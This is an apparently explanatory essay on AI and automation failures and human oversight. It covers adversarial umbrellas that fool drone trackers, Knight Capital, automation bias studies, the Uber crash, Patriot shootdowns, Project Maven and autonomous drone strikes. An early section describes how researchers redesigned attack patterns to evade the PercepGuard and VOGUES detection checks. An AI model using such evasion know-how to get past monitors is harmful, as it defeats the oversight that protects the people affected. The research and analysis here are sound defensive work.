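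*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a patterned umbrella against drones that follow a person. The drone's software draws a box around the person in each image and keeps its distance steady by keeping the box the same size. If the person opens the umbrella and the software draws its box around a small part of the pattern, the box shrinks as if the person had walked away, so the drone flies closer. If the box shrinks to half its height, a drone that started 12 metres away will approach to about 6 metres.

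They flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the software inside them.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m (range of a net gun) | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 80% |

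These rates are rough because each drone made only ten flights. Six crashes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%. Only one of the team's umbrella designs fooled the commercial drones. In tests against tracking models the researchers knew completely, the best designs brought the drone within half a metre every time, but a person carried the drone and moved it according to the size of the box.

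### Why the average error rate stops being useful

In ordinary use, a system's error rate is an average over the situations it encounters. Write p(x) for how often situation x occurs and e(x) for the chance of an error in it:

average error rate = sum over all x of p(x) × e(x)

An opponent doesn't leave the choice of x to chance. If A is the set of situations that the opponent can bring about, the rate that matters is

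worst-case error rate = maximum over x in A of e(x)

Suppose a detector encounters 10,000 equally common situations and always fails in ten of them. Its average error rate is 0.1%, but an opponent who can create one of those ten can make it fail every time. An opponent who owns a copy of the detector can find one by trying situations at random, with a 95% chance of success within about 3,000 tries. Engineers use the same calculation to work out how much testing they need, but the opponent is looking for a failure.

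If engineers fix nine of the ten failures, the average error rate falls tenfold. The opponent now needs about 30,000 random tries to find the last one, but the detector still fails every time they use it. Real attackers usually need far fewer tries, because they can use a computer to adjust a pattern step by step in whichever direction increases the error.

The opponent's power depends on A. An attacker can't produce fog on a chosen afternoon, and an umbrella has to be light enough to carry. Engineers can therefore learn something by hiring people to attack the system under realistic limits, but the success rate they measure is only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

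### Defences and their costs

Xie and colleagues tested several programs that look for suspicious tracking. PercepGuard checks whether the tracker's box moves and changes shape as a box around a pedestrian should. VOGUES compares the tracker's output with that of a separate object detector and checks the person's pose. The researchers then redesigned their pattern to get past each check. The figures are averages over four tracking models.

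| How often the check raised an alarm | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Original attack | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack redesigned to avoid the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard looked useful until the attackers took it into account. VOGUES still caught about half of the redesigned attacks, but it raised the alarm more often for an ordinary umbrella than for those attacks, so operators would soon learn to ignore it where umbrellas are common. A defence tested only against attackers who don't know about it may therefore be much weaker than it looks.

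Training a model on examples of attacks can also help, but slightly altered attacks still worked against KataGo after it was repaired this way. The approach is also less developed for drones that track objects, because most such methods are for models that label images. One existing defence for trackers cleans up each image before using it, but Xie and colleagues judge it too slow for a drone in flight.

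A second kind of sensor is probably more effective against this trick. A laser rangefinder would measure the distance to the umbrella directly, whatever pattern was on it. It would add cost, weight and power consumption to a small drone, and researchers have shown that attackers can deceive laser sensors too. Still, the attacker would have to deceive both sensors at once. A car could similarly check a 5 km/h sign against a map, though it might then ignore a genuine temporary limit.

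Engineers can also limit what the controller can do. A drone programmed not to fly within three metres of anything would be harder to crash with an umbrella, as long as it measured the distance independently of the tracker. But it could not follow its owner through a doorway. The Mini 4 Pro never crashed in the tests, though it came within range of a net gun in six flights out of ten. The researchers suspect that it verifies its tracking in a way the two lighter drones do not.

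## When can an error be stopped before it does harm?

A patterned umbrella can fool a drone, but the drone does no damage if something stops it before it crashes. To stop an error, a person or device has to notice it while there is still time to act, and must have a way to intervene, such as a brake or an off switch. The system also needs a *fail-safe state*, a condition it can fall back to without causing harm, such as a train coming to a stop.

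| | Chess program | Shopping site | Train | Aircraft in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone or something notices | The player sees the bad move | Sales fall or customers complain | The driver sees the danger, or track equipment detects a train passing a red signal | Crew and instruments, though a faulty sensor can mislead both |
| Time to act | Unlimited | Hours or days | Often less than a minute | Seconds near the ground, minutes at cruising height |
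| Means to intervene | Close the program | Restore the old version | Emergency brake | Pilots take the controls |
| Fail-safe state | An abandoned game | A plain list of bestsellers | A stopped train | None until it lands |

The chess program meets all four conditions without anyone planning for them, but railway engineers had to build them in. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train instead of leaving it without brakes. A stopped train can still be in danger, for instance in a burning tunnel.

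An airliner cannot stop in mid-air. In June 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had working controls and more than four minutes before impact, but they did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Handing control to a person is a common fallback in system design, but it is safe only if that person can work out what is happening in time.

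### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that errors are almost impossible to stop in systems that combine *interactive complexity* with *tight coupling*. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see, so an error is hard to notice and understand. Tight coupling means that parts are linked so directly that a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

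| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Assembly lines, post offices | Dams, railways |
| Complex interactions | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |

Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it had closed, and they cut back the emergency water that would have cooled the reactor.

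Perrow argued that no organisation can fully manage a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complex failures require people on the spot to improvise, but tight coupling requires them to follow a plan made in advance, instantly and without question. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. He concluded that serious accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable, and that society should give up some of these systems, including nuclear power.

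Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disagreed with Perrow after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. Carrier crews follow strict procedures in normal operations, yet even a junior sailor may halt a landing if they see danger. Perrow thought organisations could not combine obedience and improvisation in roughly this way. His defenders can reply that a few safe decades do not rule out a rare catastrophe, just as a few thousand flights are little evidence that software will fail less than once in a billion hours.

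Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, objected that Perrow offered no way to measure complexity or coupling, and that most disasters have ordinary causes such as ignored warnings. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had at first made a similar mistake. Calling an accident inevitable also means only that one will happen eventually, which could be in ten years or ten thousand. Complexity and coupling help explain why an error might be hard to stop, but Perrow's case that some accidents are unavoidable is much less convincing.

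### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, ordinary software far simpler than most AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the markets until it had traded the right number of shares. On 1 August 2012 it kept sending orders after it should have stopped. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of them.

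The program ran on eight servers. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of them but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that this function used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new code also reused the on/off setting that had once activated the old function. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth sent out trades continuously.

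In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

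Staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent them 97 emails that named the old function as the source of an error. These emails weren't designed as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but they couldn't tell where it came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

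The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. If the unwanted positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Only an automatic limit could have stopped the program that quickly. Knight could also have put the program in a fail-safe state by disconnecting it from the market, but it had no procedure for when staff should do so, and they searched for the fault while the program kept trading.

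They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left the old function to handle the orders there as well, which spread the fault from one server to all eight.

### Speed and identical copies

For an error that keeps doing damage until somebody stops it,

**harm ≈ harm per minute × minutes until it stops**

Knight would have lost about $50 million instead of $460 million if it had stopped after five minutes, based on its average rate of loss. Someone entering orders by hand might have made the same mistake, but would have placed only a few wrong orders before a colleague asked what was going on.

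The attempted repair turned a local fault into a correlated failure, like that of the level crossings that share software and fail in the same weather. Companies run identical software everywhere because it is cheap to copy and easy to update, but this also makes it easy for a bad update to spread.

A common precaution is to install new code on a few machines at a time. Knight did this over several days, but the trading scheme the code was written for did not start until 1 August. The gradual installation therefore could not expose the problem with the old function while little was at stake.

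The case partly fits Perrow's theory. Decisions from 2003, 2005 and 2012 interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, and the damage spread too fast for staff to understand it. But the SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode, which supports Hopkins's objection. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

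### Why supervision weakens as automation improves

Companies often respond to worries about automation by having a person monitor it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this works less well than it sounds. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to and leave the rest to a human operator, who then has to watch for failures that almost never happen. People do this badly, and their attention starts to slip within about half an hour.

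A pilot who rarely flies by hand also gets worse at it, but the autopilot is most likely to hand over control when something unusual has happened and flying takes more skill than normal. The pilot also needs time to work out what the aircraft is doing. More reliable automation gives operators less practice on the job, so they may need more training.

Better automation can still reduce harm overall. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a year and its supervisor catches 90, so ten get through. Engineers then improve the system until it makes ten errors a year, but the supervisor, who now rarely sees one, catches half, so five get through. The harm falls by half, although the error rate falls by 90%. If the supervisor caught none, ten would get through, as many as before the improvement.

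### Two experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice against the evidence, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied it by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries. They point to fatal accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 as one reason for concern.

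Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished its testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

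Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

That may be right, but switching is not always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so deferring to a well-tested adviser could be sensible. There were also few people at the top of the scale, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering both factual questions about AI correctly.

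Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
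|---|---|---|
| Switched after wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched after wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. They also got more practice rounds right, 77% compared with 52%, but the difference in following the AI remained when the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers suggest that military training helps, which is plausible but unproven. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. No lives depended on the answers in either group, and officers in combat would be under far more pressure.

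The researchers read the last row as a sign that both groups distrusted good advice. The row probably overstates that distrust. Judging by the number of rounds, its figures seem to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right.

People sometimes reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Teaching operators to distrust machines would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

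### The Uber crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

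| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Labels her an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
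| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path; detects an emergency and starts a one-second wait | Looking down |
| 1 | Still waiting | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to plan a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
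| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never identified that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one, even though she was walking steadily.

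Uber had added the one-second wait because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The company relied on the safety driver to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when the wait began. After the wait, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. If it couldn't, the software slowed the car gently, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe.

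The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but on a British test track, the standard car also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

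The safety driver had been streaming a television show and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak oversight of its drivers, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

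The driver's behaviour was inexcusable, but it was predictable from Bainbridge's argument. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had cameras that showed where its drivers were looking, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). Afterwards Uber brought back the second person, monitored drivers' attention as they drove, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and phased out the one-second wait.

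### Why Stanislav Petrov doubted the alarm

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered it.

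Petrov had good reasons to doubt the alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would invite retaliation without destroying the Soviet arsenal. The warning system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing, although real missiles would not have been in range for several more minutes. He also had a few minutes to think and the authority to report a malfunction.

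Petrov's case, often cited as proof that humans should supervise dangerous machines, shows that a person can catch an error that the machine's designers did not foresee. But it is only one case, and it became famous because he guessed correctly. He later said that he had been only about half sure. If the attack had been real, the same decision would have delayed the Soviet response. He also did not control any missiles, so others would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. An officer with less time, no second source of information and orders to pass on every alarm might well have reported an attack.

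### When a human in the loop reduces risk

A *human in the loop* is a person who has to approve a system's actions or can override them. The phrase covers very different jobs. Someone who reviews 200 recommendations an hour has 18 seconds for each, and if they see only what the system saw, they will catch little besides obvious errors. A supervisor with ten minutes for each, a separate source of information and regular practice at doing the job by hand could catch far more.

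What the system does when the person does nothing also matters. If waiting is safe, a system that waits for approval fails safely when its supervisor is distracted, whereas Uber's car kept driving. When harm happens too quickly for anyone to respond, people can still help by setting automatic limits in advance. Knight, for example, could have connected its $2 million limit to its trading software.

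A human supervisor who cannot prevent harm may still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. Uber's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge the company. Elish's term only partly fits the case, since an attentive driver could probably have saved Herzberg. But Uber chose to depend on one person's attention for hours at a time, even though it had the means to check whether that person was watching the road.

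Organisations can measure how well their supervisors work by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If a supervisor misses most of the planted errors, the organisation should assume that most real ones will get through too.

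## How does the risk change when AI selects targets for weapons?

"AI targeting" can mean that a person approves every target, or that people decide only where to send a drone and what kinds of object it may attack. The difference affects risk because a supervisor can stop an error only if they still have a decision to make.

### From sensor to strike

An attack takes several steps, with or without AI. Sensors collect images and signals. Someone finds an object in them, works out what it is and decides whether to attack it. The weapon then has to reach the object, which may be moving, and afterwards someone checks what it hit. Soldiers call this sequence the *kill chain*.

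Software can now do much of this work. According to UNIAN's *Ми створили монстра*, a Ukrainian summary of New York Times reporting, drones in Ukraine can perform tasks including take-off, navigation, target recognition, pursuit and the final dive without a pilot. The risk depends most on which decision a person still makes.

| | Software proposes targets | Software holds a target | Software chooses the target |
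|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Project Maven (United States) | Drones with "last-mile" guidance | Russia's V2U drone, according to Ukrainian analysts |
| Last decision a person makes | Whether to attack this target | Which object to attack | Where to send the weapon and what kinds of object it may attack |
| Work left to the software | Marking or ranking possible targets | Following the object the pilot marked | Finding an object of a listed kind and steering into it |
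| Typical error | Someone approves a bad proposal | The software loses the object and follows something nearby | The software misidentifies an object, or finds the right kind of object in the wrong place |

Only the weapons in the last column are autonomous weapons.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how contractors trained Project Maven's algorithms on drone footage to pick out people and vehicles. A program from the company Palantir then shows the results on one screen, together with data from satellites, radar and other sources.

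Israel reportedly has similar systems, called Lavender and The Gospel, which generate and rank targets for people to approve. Officers told +972 Magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, which would make their approval close to a formality. The Israeli military rejects this description. It told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

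Both armies in Ukraine routinely use drone software that keeps tracking a target. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and if jamming then cuts the radio link, the drone can still finish its dive. A person has chosen the vehicle but can't call off the attack once the link is lost.

### How a cheap drone can choose its own target

A drone that chooses its own target needs little beyond what a drone with last-mile guidance already has. In both, onboard software draws boxes around objects in each camera image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. With last-mile guidance, the pilot picks the box, while in an autonomous drone the software does, for instance by choosing the highest-scoring box whose label is on its target list. Either drone then steers to keep the box in the middle of the picture until it hits something. According to Hindustan Times, the two can share the same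 airframe, camera and computer.

Target-selection software can be very narrow. A classifier that recognises one kind of object is enough, and it can run on a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that Nvidia sells to students and developers from $249. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) attributes Russia's progress to narrow machine-learning functions like this rather than to any breakthrough in advanced AI.

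Whoever programs the drone also has to decide how sure it must be before it attacks. Let p be the chance that the object is a real target, V the value its users place on destroying one, and C the cost they assign to hitting the wrong thing. Attacking is worthwhile in their eyes if

p × V > (1 − p) × C

which means

**p > C / (V + C)**

If they count a wrong hit as nine times as bad as a right hit is good, the drone should strike only when p is at least 90%. The threshold drops to 10% if they count a wrong hit as only a ninth as bad. A commander who approves each strike can reconsider that judgment each time, knowing who is nearby. For an autonomous drone, somebody sets the threshold before launch, for places they may never have seen. The drone explodes or crashes whether or not it finds a target, so an army that cares little about wrong hits has a reason to set the threshold low. The program's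 score may also be a poor estimate of p, as it was for the calf that the farmer's gate misclassified as a sheep.

Armies seem to have moved quickly from drones that follow a target picked by an operator to drones that pick their own. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target. In April 2026 Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian analysts had found a computer in it that could run recognition software, but no equipment that would let an operator control it, and the drones had appeared to select targets on their own.

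### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. The drones had no radio link to their operators. As one approached, its software selected a target, most likely the station's propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation published on 24 August.

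On its way to the tanks, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died later of their injuries.

Ukrainian investigators found that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Two contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules. The Russians had not encrypted them, so the investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified which kinds of object to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* identifies the aircraft as a Molniya, a mass-produced model that Russia had begun testing with AI guidance in May. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. It said it does not sell them in Russia,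 but many resellers offer used ones.

If this account is right, the classifier may not have made a mistake. The drone killed three people because it flew into a building, which a human pilot with a poor video link might also have done. If it had flown better, it would have attacked propane tanks in a city, possibly killing more people. Better recognition software would not have made the attack safer for the people at the petrol station.

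There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but that doesn't prove the software chose the target. A drone flying to preset coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either, and the terrain images are evidence only of how the drone navigated. The list of object types is better evidence that the software chose, because a drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for one. But the list shows only what the software could attack, which is presumably why the propane tanks are only the "most likely" target on 6 July.

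The people who examined the wreckage were also on one side of the war, so Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report, presents the drone's autonomy as Ukraine's conclusion. Nvidia's confirmation supports their account of the hardware but not of what the software did. News reports also disagree about where the modules came from. Tom's Hardware describes modules from this attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says experts found them in the wreckage of other drones. Autonomous targeting is the most plausible explanation, but an independent examination would make that conclusion much firmer.

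Even on that reading, people sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and the software chose only which object to hit there. A drone told to search a whole district for fuel tanks would have far more chances to pick something its operators never considered. Gwara Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Russia had already used the V2U against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May.

Bondar told the New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her April report had said that Russia kept using such drones despite civilian casualties, so there may have been earlier civilian deaths that were not documented. Soldiers may also have died this way earlier. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) limits the claim to deaths that Russia inflicted. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026)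 relays, with the caveat "if true", a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that ten autonomous quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a one-off test two years before, under instructions to destroy everything they encountered.

### Two friendly aircraft, shot down in eleven days

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire at incoming missiles automatically or with its crew approving each launch. It classifies what its radar detects using rules that engineers wrote about speed, height and flight path, with no machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side.

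| | British Tornado, 23 March | US Navy F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | Kevin Main and David Williams | Nathan White |
| Classified as | A missile that homes in on radar | A ballistic missile |
| Friendly identification signal | The battery received none, probably because of a fault in the aircraft | The system still treated the aircraft as a missile |
| What the crew did | Fired in self-defence | Made the launchers ready in automatic mode, by one account |

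The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's criteria for identifying a radar-homing missile covered many types from around the world instead of just those Iraq might have had, and the Tornado's descent met them. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information about the wider airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats, not on spotting false alarms. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

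After that, commanders kept launchers on standby to give people more control. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. A battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile, and the commander ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to.

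In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the Patriot's identification of friendly aircraft, the poor links between batteries and other sensors, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriots defended. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone. The two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 flights.

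These cases fit automation bias, but the crews had less reason to doubt the machine than it seems in hindsight. They believed a missile was about to hit something, and they lacked the independent information that helped Stanislav Petrov in 1983. The Patriot also did its main job of intercepting ballistic missiles, which could have killed many people, and a slower procedure might have let one through.

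### Project Maven in Somalia

Software that only proposes targets is harder to assess, because people make the final decision and armies seldom disclose what the software contributed. Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths in war, tried to assess one such system, Maven, in Somalia, where the US military introduced it in December 2017. Shabibi published the analysis with The Intercept in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the counts, from which readers can calculate deaths per strike.

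| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average number of deaths per strike.

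Maven may still have contributed to the 35, because it is meant to speed up targeting and so may have enabled commanders to carry out more strikes. But President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Until then, American forces could strike there only if they were nearly certain that no civilians would be harmed. Looser rules could explain both the larger number of strikes and the greater harm from each. Most of the "before" period fell under the stricter rules and all of the "after" period under the looser ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of Maven.

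Chance could also explain the higher share of harmful strikes. If "1 in 7" means 9 strikes out of 64 and "more than 1 in 5" means about 32 out of 153, the share rose by about 7 percentage points. Even if we treat the strikes as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 18.

The counts are uncertain too. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information for the years before 2019. The same page estimates that incidents with at least fair evidence have caused 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007. The new comparison counts at least 104 in four years, so it presumably includes incidents with weaker evidence.

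The official figures are a poor alternative. After a strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five terrorists and assessed that no civilians had died. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead, and called this its first confirmed case of civilian casualties in Somalia, The Intercept (2019) reported. The strike team, operating under the loosened rules, had mistaken the two for an adult man, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). Supporters of Maven hope software will prevent this kind of human error.

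The analysis gives a reason to doubt claims that AI made American strikes more accurate, since civilian harm per strike did not visibly fall. The change in the rules could have hidden an improvement, however. The analysis also doesn't show that Maven caused civilian deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The Pentagon could help settle the matter by disclosing which strikes used the software.

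Knowing that AI was involved in a strike may not be enough to establish what caused a mistake. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, the AI system Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. If he was right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but a person wrongly judged it to be a threat.

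In February 2024 an official of US Central Command said that the Maven software had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. The strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars. This does not establish that Maven caused the casualty.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the building was inside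 the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016.

The strike, the deaths and the building's history are well established, but AI's part is not. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in *Foreign Policy In Focus*, cites Reuters as reporting that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven therefore probably supported this one. But software that supports nearly every strike will also have supported nearly every mistaken strike, even if it makes mistakes less common.

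*Це доступно кожному*, from Ukraine's Channel 24, relays the most direct evidence, a later Bloomberg report that "excessive reliance on AI" contributed to the strike. That phrase could mean that software proposed the school as a target, or that staff skipped a check because software had already processed the data. The report is a reason to take AI's involvement seriously, but we can't say how much difference it made without knowing what the software produced and who reviewed it.

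If a target list still showed the school as part of the base, an officer working from paper maps might have approved the same strike without any AI. Software could make this worse by passing along an outdated record faster than anyone checks it. The company Vals later found that commercial language models often marked the school as a target in satellite images, but this isn't evidence of what happened in Minab.

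### The case for autonomous weapons

Armies have practical reasons to want weapons that choose targets. Russia and Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily along the front that many drones fail before they arrive. A drone that chooses its own target can operate without a radio link, so there is no link to jam and no signal that reveals where its operator is. The operator can also stay further from the fighting, according to the Czech news channel ČT24. A fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming and keeps a person in control, but it limits how far the drone can fly.

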